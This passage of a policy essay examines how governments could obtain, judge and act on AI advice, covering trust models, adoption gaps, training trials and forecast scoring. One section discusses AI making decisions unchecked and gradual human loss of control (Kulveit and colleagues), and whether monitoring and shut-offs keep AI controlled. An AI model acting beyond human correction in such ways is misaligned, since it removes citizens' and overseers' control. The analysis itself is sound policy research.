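The second term corrects for the minister's initial guess, and the third pushes against the AI. If t = r_P / (1 + r_A) is the trust the minister places in the AI relative to everything else, the strength of the push is

Δ = (1 + 1/r_A) · p·t / [(1 − p)(1 + t)² + p]

In an invented case, the official believes a new tax will raise £8 billion, and the minister's initial guess is the same. The AI predicts £12 billion. The minister trusts the official as much as the initial guess, and trusts the AI twice as much, so r_A is 1, r_P is 2 and t is 1. The table shows the results in billions of pounds.

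| Chance that the minister asks the AI | Official's recommendation | Minister's estimate without the AI | Minister's estimate with the AI | Typical distance from the official's target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 8.0 | – | 0 |
| 50% | 6.4 | 7.2 | 9.6 | 1.3 |
| 67% | 5.3 | 6.7 | 9.3 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 5.2 | 8.6 | 1.1 |
| 100% | 0.0 | – | 8.0 | 0 |

The more likely the minister is to ask the AI, the more the official exaggerates in the opposite direction. If the minister always asks, the official says that the tax will raise nothing, and the minister ends up estimating £8 billion, the same as without the AI. If the AI was right, the official has cancelled out good advice. The official does worst when the minister is likely but not certain to ask, because no single recommendation suits both cases. As the minister trusts the AI more, the official at first exaggerates more, but beyond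 a certain point exaggerates less, because the AI's advice largely determines the minister's estimate anyway.

Real officials would rarely go so far. The model's minister trusts every recommendation, but a real one would be suspicious of a tax that raised nothing, and officials who exaggerated would lose their credibility. Liu and Sinchaisri show that the official exaggerates less when the official has something to lose by it. A minister could also avoid much of the problem by showing officials the AI's answer and asking why theirs was different.

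Liu and Sinchaisri also ran an experiment in which 69 participants on a university course played city managers and made forecasts. The advice was written beforehand and labelled as coming from a city's AI system, a personal AI or a human expert. When participants saw advice from both AI sources, they based their final forecasts about 35 per cent on their own first forecast, 37 per cent on the city's system and 28 per cent on the personal AI. The average error fell from 30.3 to 24.9 when the city's system gave exaggerated advice designed to cancel the personal AI's error, but the difference could be due to chance.

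In some rounds, participants had to type a short code within a few seconds to see the personal AI's advice. They saw it in 51 per cent of rounds with a four-character code and 25 per cent of rounds with a ten-character code. Part of the drop came from people who tried but ran out of time, and the order of the rounds may have contributed. Still, 20 of the 69 participants never saw the advice in the ten rounds that required a code. Ministers would have much stronger reasons to make an effort, but they would also face bigger obstacles.

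### Letting AI decide

Officials don't need to understand, trust or even read advice if AI makes the decision. In the earlier invented example, an adviser that was right 90 per cent of the time led the government to do the right thing only about 19 per cent of the time. If the AI made the decisions and the government still carried out half of them in time, that figure would rise to 45 per cent. If the AI also carried out every decision promptly, it would rise to 90 per cent, but the AI would carry out the wrong decision the other 10 per cent of the time, with nobody able to stop it. Questions would no longer wait for the cabinet, so decisions could keep up even if events came ten times faster.

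Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose control of their societies in this way, without any AI deliberately seizing power. People influence governments and economies partly through deliberate choices, such as voting, and partly because governments and companies need their work. A state funded by taxes on AI companies' profits, for example, has less reason to do what its citizens want than one funded by taxes on their wages. Making each AI system follow its owner's intentions would not solve this problem, so even honest and competent AI decision-makers could leave most people powerless.

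Their argument is about AI replacing people throughout society, and delegating one kind of decision would not have that effect. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption. A more doubtful assumption is that governments will keep handing over decisions once they notice they are losing influence. Farrell and Shalizi argue in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that even human-level AI gives no reason to expect a bureaucracy without humans.

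A government could also try to take decisions back if delegation went badly, but this would become harder over time if officials lost the knowledge needed to judge those decisions, as in Cohen and Levinthal's lockout. Delegation is safest where mistakes are easy to see and reverse, which they seldom are in strategic decisions.

### Will institutions keep setting the pace?

Some researchers doubt that AI will change institutions soon. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that new technologies spread only as fast as people and organisations can change how they work. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened the first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity, because factories first had to reorganise around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to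 take decades to spread too, especially where errors are dangerous. For example, an AI tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

They also expect people to stay in control. They agree that having a person approve every AI decision usually fails, because the person becomes a rubber stamp or loses out to a less careful competitor. But they think that audits, continuous monitoring and automatic shut-offs can keep AI under control without this, and that poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be profitable. This argument is more convincing for self-driving cars, where crashes quickly reveal a careless company, than for strategic advice. Their analysis also excludes military AI, and therefore some of the decisions for which governments most need advice.

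The evidence from 2026 on how people use AI mostly supports them. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, 62 per cent of people surveyed in May 2026 used generative AI, but only a quarter of those users did so every day. Demirer and colleagues found that AI increased the amount of code far more than the amount of finished software. But the company that told its developers to double their output shows that organisations can change quickly when their leaders insist, though this may reduce oversight.

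Two of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about AI's abilities look less secure. One was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. By summer 2026 the best bots on Metaculus had matched professional forecasters on a range of questions broader than geopolitics, so the prediction may still hold, but only narrowly.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not outdo trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The 2026 persuasion experiments did not test this, because giving away part of a £1 bonus hardly harms anyone. But they also said that AI would be much easier to control if fears of superhuman persuasion proved unfounded, and AI has now beaten expert persuaders at changing people's political views.

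Two later papers refine this position. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research, breaks the pattern. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but still think organisations will limit how fast society changes. They also say institutions need serious reform, and criticise people who identify a bottleneck, such as slow drug trials, without asking how to speed it up safely.

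MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect institutions to be slow, so the main disagreement is about how quickly events will move. Governments will have time to learn from their mistakes if AI's effects take decades to arrive, but slow institutions will be dangerous if AI research causes an intelligence explosion. Narayanan allows for an intelligence explosion as an exception, and governments would most need good advice in that case.

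Individual leaders can adopt AI much faster than their institutions can. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories to benefit from electricity, but a minister only has to open a chatbot, as Peter Kyle did. Ministers may therefore spend years consulting AI privately and irregularly while their departments have no agreed way of using it. Officials would then have to give advice without knowing what else the minister had heard, and Liu and Sinchaisri's model predicts that they will do worst in that situation.

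## Can the capacity to use AI advice be built in advance?

Governments could do some of the slow work before they urgently need advice. For example, a department could agree on how it will use AI before its minister starts consulting a chatbot in private. The table lists the main proposals and the obstacle each one addresses.

| Preparation | Obstacle |
|---|---|
| Secure access to current AI models | Officials have no AI adviser, or an outdated one |
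| Staff training | Officials can't tell good advice from bad |
| Expert intermediaries | Ministers can't follow technical advice |
| Scored forecasts alongside official ones | Nobody knows how reliable the adviser is |
| Crisis exercises with AI advisers | Leaders first use the system when mistakes cost most |
| Decisions prepared in advance | Leaders accept advice but act too late |

### The adoption gap

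Vaintrob (2025) argued in *The AI Adoption Gap* that the US federal government was falling behind private companies in using AI. Private-sector job adverts were four times as likely to involve AI as public-sector ones, and the Defense Department accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of federal AI contracts. Vaintrob expected the gap to widen because agencies had few technical staff, old computer systems and little reward for trying anything new. Companies that use AI well also gain money and experience that help them use the next system.

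A government that fell far behind in adopting AI might not understand new dangers in time to respond, and AI companies could gain too much influence over it. After a disaster, it might also rush to adopt AI without time to test it. But Vaintrob thought adopting AI carelessly now would be dangerous too. Whoever controlled the systems could use them to subvert the government, an unsafe system could fail catastrophically, and rival states might speed up their own adoption in response.

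A year later, Brookings found that federal adoption had accelerated, but a few large agencies still accounted for much of it. Companies' use of AI was growing too, so the gap may not have closed.

Vaintrob argues that speed and safety are not generally in conflict, and divides the recommendations into three groups. Some measures improve both, such as hiring technical staff, repairing data systems and letting one agency rely on another's security approval. An agency with good technical staff can buy AI sooner and test what it buys.

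Other measures mainly reduce risk. They include testing AI before high-stakes use, keeping staff who can take over if a system fails, drawing "red lines" around unacceptable uses, and agreeing beforehand how to respond if those lines are crossed. Vaintrob wants these safeguards to be few and easy to follow, because agencies will drop burdensome ones in a crisis.

The remaining measures would speed up adoption at agencies where it matters most, such as the National Security Council and the State Department. Developers would adapt their products for use in secure settings, and agencies would work out which of their tasks AI could do and what would count as success.

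Most of these measures would help officials obtain AI advice, but fewer would help ministers judge or act on it. Vaintrob acknowledges that leaders' poor judgement, political polarisation and short-sighted incentives also limit what a government can do.

### If the government stays slow

Vaintrob also considers what to do if these efforts fail. If the federal government became too weak to respond to major threats, others would have to do some of its work. Independent auditors could test AI models, countries such as the UK or the Netherlands could set up institutions to govern AI, and safety researchers could work directly with AI companies. These groups could replace some of the government's expertise but not its authority. For example, an auditor might discover that a model helps people build weapons but couldn't ban the model or sign a treaty about it.

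Alternatively, the government might neglect AI for years and then adopt it hurriedly. For this case, Vaintrob suggests preparing standby teams of experts whom agencies could borrow at short notice, along with tested tools, training courses and a list of likely failures.

A government in crisis would still have to approve the outside experts, buy the tools and train staff to use them, which might take as long as developing its own. The preparation is therefore much more useful if the government takes part, for example by clearing the experts to read secret material and signing contracts that take effect on request. The UK could assemble outside scientists in January 2020 because it already had a procedure for doing so. Even then, officials and modellers needed more than ten months to work well together, so a standby team should also meet the people it would advise.

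### Access and trigger points

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote that British and American civil servants doing sensitive work could not easily use the best public AI models. They proposed that governments relax their requirements, start training staff and sign confidentiality agreements with developers to cover future models.

Such agreements could shorten the wait for security clearance. In the earlier hypothetical case, the newest model available to officials was 9 to 13 months old. If security staff could start work four months before each release, the newest available model would be 5 to 9 months old.

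MacAskill and Moorhouse also want people to agree in advance on a trigger point that marks the start of an intelligence explosion. Otherwise each advance may seem too small to justify a response. Their example is the point at which AI does half the work of machine learning researchers.

That trigger might leave too little time. Suppose that human effort stays constant and AI's research effort grows 25-fold a year, the rate they estimate for AI researchers in general. AI's effort has to grow ninefold for its share of the work to rise from 10 to 50 per cent, which takes about eight months (ln 9 / ln 25 = 0.68 years). Reaching 90 per cent takes another eight months. A government that needs a year to pass a law should therefore choose an earlier trigger.

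Someone also has to measure AI's share of the work. "Half the work" could mean half the hours or half the tasks, and AI companies hold most of the data. The government would need a right to see those data. It would also need everyone to accept a definition before the answer became inconvenient.

A trigger is useful only if it leads to a response, so the agreement could say who will meet, within how many days, and which powers they will consider using. The American cities that tested new letters provide indirect evidence that this would help. They usually adopted a successful design if it was for a letter they already sent, but almost never if the letter was new. A prepared decision would similarly give advice a place in an existing routine. But adopting a better tax letter is easy for a city, and ministers could still ignore a trigger if the agreed response was painful.

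### What training can do

*Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2021) provides the most encouraging evidence on training. It studied Pakistani "deputy ministers", officials entering senior posts after a competitive exam. A lottery assigned some a book on econometrics, the statistical methods economists use to identify causes, and others a self-help book. Both groups watched lectures by their book's author, wrote graded essays and discussed how to apply what they had learned.

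The officials then chose between deworming children and building school computer labs, and chose again after reading about a randomised trial of deworming. Among those who had studied econometrics, the share choosing deworming rose from 40 to 80 per cent. The only ones who changed their choice had expected a smaller benefit than the trial found, which suggests that they were responding to the result. The researchers had hinted that they preferred the computer labs, so a wish to please them doesn't explain the change. The officials' greater interest in quantitative evidence persisted six months after the training.

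The experiment shows that officials can learn to change their minds for good reasons. These officials had a strong incentive to study, though, because the course counted towards their graduation and affected their later postings. A serving minister would have less time and less to gain. Strategic advice also rarely comes with a randomised trial, so knowing how to read one would be little help in deciding on a treaty.

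Training people on a particular AI system can greatly increase how much they use it. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly divided 1,559 Pakistani trial judges into three groups. The first received an AI assistant called JudgeGPT and training on how to use it, the second received the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course. The first group used the assistant four times as much as the second. Districts with a typical share of judges from the first group resolved 6.3 per cent more cases a year than the average, with no increase in appeals. Chen and Bao (2026), in *Training for Technology*, found that even about ten minutes of training raised law students' use of AI from 26 to 41 per cent.

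People can use AI more without getting better at judging its output. The JudgeGPT training steered judges towards editing and summarising, and away from broad legal questions whose answers are harder to check. According to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*, the training also made judges more likely to decide a case themselves and use AI only to write up their reasoning. This is sensible in a court, but strategic advice answers broad questions, so officials who learned to avoid such questions would be no better prepared to use it.

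A trial with doctors tested judgement more directly. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 Pakistani doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. They diagnosed six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent on average, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others. All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped, but it did not stop bad advice from lowering their scores. The West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than civilians did, but their training may not have been the reason.

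Training individuals may also do little if their organisation stays the same. *Increasing the capacity of policy agencies to use research findings* (Williamson, Barker and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial of a year-long programme at six health policy agencies in Sydney. Each agency started at a randomly chosen time. The programme combined workshops for staff and leaders with goal-setting and contact with researchers. Staff became more confident in using research, and leaders reported better systems for supporting it, but research use did not clearly increase overall. With only six agencies, the trial could have missed a worthwhile effect.

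The use of research to persuade other people did increase significantly. An agency might likewise learn to quote AI in support of policies it had already chosen.

### Expert intermediaries

A government could appoint people who understand both a policy area and the weaknesses of AI models to explain AI advice to ministers. The evidence on similar roles is disappointing. *A randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of knowledge translation and exchange* (Dobbins, Hanna and colleagues, 2009) compared ways of bringing research on childhood obesity to 108 Canadian public health departments. Some departments got access to an online library, some also got emails with relevant findings, and some got both plus a "knowledge broker", who helped staff find and apply research. None clearly changed how much research influenced a recent decision. The emails without a broker increased the number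 of evidence-based policies and programmes, but adding a broker did not produce a significant increase.

However, one full-time broker served 30 departments. If the broker worked 220 days that year, each department got about seven days of the broker's time, including preparation. A chief scientific adviser who works with one government every day might achieve much more. *Does knowledge brokering improve the quality of rapid review proposals?* (2017) found only one study that had tested brokers' effect on policymakers' use of research. That study found no overall effect, but some benefit for the organisations least receptive to research.

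AI could also act as the intermediary. *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use* (de Silva, 2026) describes a registered trial in which 30 Sri Lankan officials will be able to question an AI system about government documents and evaluations of development projects until the end of September 2027, while 30 others will not. The trial is so small that it can detect only a large effect. It will test whether AI helps officials find evidence produced by people, which is easier than helping them judge a strategy proposed by an AI.

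### Forecasts and exercises

A ministry could record an AI adviser's forecasts next to its own and score both. A common measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − x)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Suppose the ministry gives a ceasefire a 60 per cent chance of lasting until June and the AI gives it 80 per cent. If the ceasefire lasts, the ministry scores 0.16 and the AI scores 0.04. If it fails, the ministry scores 0.36 and the AI scores 0.64. Over many forecasts, the ministry could use the scores to see on which subjects the AI deserved more weight than its analysts.

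American intelligence agencies' crowd forecasts had a good record, but many analysts and policymakers didn't know about it. A ministry should therefore print the scores for past forecasts in the same briefing as new ones. Some experimental evidence supports this. Students who discussed questions with an AI assistant trusted a reliable assistant more than an unreliable one only when they learned the right answers. But they learned the answers within minutes, and a minister might have to wait months to find out whether a forecast was right.

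Crisis exercises could provide faster feedback. Ministers and officials would handle an invented crisis with an AI adviser that was sometimes wrong, and find out afterwards which advice they should have rejected. Exercises should include deadlines, because some AI models in Payne's simulated nuclear crises behaved very differently when time was running out. The exercises would also reveal practical problems, such as an adviser that can't read the necessary intelligence or a minister who doesn't know who can authorise a ban.

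An exercise can reveal a problem that nobody then fixes. In 2016 the UK rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. The official report concluded that the country was not ready for a severe pandemic, but the government had not carried out many of the recommendations when Covid-19 arrived. People may also behave differently in a real crisis, when they are frightened and their careers are at risk. A government could at least test whether practice improves performance by randomly choosing which departments train first and comparing all of them in a later exercise.

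### Which preparations last?

Skills learned on today's AI may be of little use with a system that works differently. The judges' course on one particular assistant increased use far more than the general course did, so the most effective way to get officials to use AI may also be the quickest to go out of date. But if ten minutes of training makes a difference, a government can repeat it with every new model. Longer courses should teach skills that don't depend on the model, such as how to weigh evidence.

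Staff turnover affects both kinds of training. If a quarter of trained officials leave each year, only 42 per cent remain after three years. The lifetimes in the table are rough judgements.

| Investment | What makes it lose value | Likely lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power to act | Repeal, or a threat the law didn't foresee | Many years |
| Habit of questioning advice | New leaders who discourage it | Years, if newcomers learn it |
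| Clear objectives | An election or a major change in events | Often until the next government |
| Skill with one AI system | A replacement that works differently | Months |
| Security clearance of one model | A better model | Months |

Investments that last may still be unhelpful or open to misuse. An objective such as "reduce harm" could last for decades because it is so vague, but it would not guide anyone. Ministers would help their advisers more by saying how much economic damage they would accept to prevent a given number of deaths, even if they had to revise the answer every year. A legal power granted in advance could be misused. Parliament can reduce this risk by making each use of the power lapse unless Parliament votes to approve it, as it did with some Covid restrictions.

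People are more likely to keep challenging advice if doing so is part of a routine. SAGE's minutes, for example, could always include uncertainties and alternative options, as Hallett recommended. A ministry could similarly attach the best objection to every AI recommendation and require a written answer. This would prompt ministers to question even advice they liked.

Starting early may also make a government dependent on AI. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied generative AI in European public administrations and found a persistent tension between empowering civil servants and making them dependent on it. Vaintrob warns that agencies could come to rely on a few suppliers, and that early success could make leaders want more automation than they can safely handle.

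Vaintrob replies that a government that adopts AI late and in a hurry will be even more dependent, because it will have no expertise of its own and little bargaining power. This is convincing about suppliers but less so about skills, because a ministry that waits keeps doing its own analysis in the meantime. One that adopts AI early has to protect that ability deliberately, for example by having staff complete one analysis in ten before they see the AI's answer. It could also keep contracts with two suppliers, in case it loses one as the Pentagon did.

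### Measuring capacity

Officials' own opinions are a poor measure of capacity. In the Sydney trial, staff described the workshops as interesting on 98 per cent of feedback forms and felt more confident, yet overall use of research did not clearly increase. How often officials agree with an AI is also a poor measure because, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) explains, agreement doesn't show whether the advice changed anyone's answer. To measure that, officials need to record their own view before they see the AI's.

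Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used two measures that avoid this problem. They had 46 doctors answer questions about skin diseases, then showed them an AI's answer with its sources. Doctors switched to the AI's answer 64.3 per cent of the time when they were wrong and it was right. They kept their own answer 64.6 per cent of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong. A perfect judge of advice would score 100 per cent on both measures.

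The sources affected both scores. The table shows how they varied with whether the doctor thought at least one source supported the AI's answer.

| Doctor's view of the sources | Switched to a right answer | Resisted a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the AI | 77% | 35% |
| None supported the AI | 34% | 92% |

The figures for resisting wrong answers come from only 48 decisions, but the difference is very large. A test for officials should therefore include some errors with convincing sources.

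Studies should report both measures, because a single score can be misleading. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested four ways of displaying advice from an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. The most detailed display raised the share of cases in which people correctly followed or rejected the advice from 61.8 to 66.9 per cent. But the score rose because people followed the AI more often, and always following it would have scored 75 per cent. They did not get better at spotting its mistakes.

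To measure how often officials resist wrong advice when their own view is right, a ministry would have to plant errors in the AI's answers to get enough cases. It needs about 96 cases in which the official is right and the AI is wrong to measure this to within 10 percentage points. If officials are right 70 per cent of the time and the AI is wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently of each other, only 7 per cent of ordinary questions produce such a case, so the ministry would need almost 1,400 questions. If it planted errors in half of the answers, it would need about 275. So many errors might make officials unusually suspicious, so the ministry should also run some tests with fewer. It should use old or invented problems to keep the planted errors out of real decisions.

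For real advice, the ministry can measure speed by recording when someone asked the question, when the answer arrived, when a person with authority read it, and when the government decided and acted. The UK locked down 45 days after SAGE's advice in September 2020, and a record like this would show how many of those days went on analysis, consultation or waiting for the Prime Minister. A reasoned refusal should count as a decision, so that the ministry can't improve its score just by following the advice. The ministry should also publish its speed together with its results on planted errors, because officials could easily become faster by checking less.
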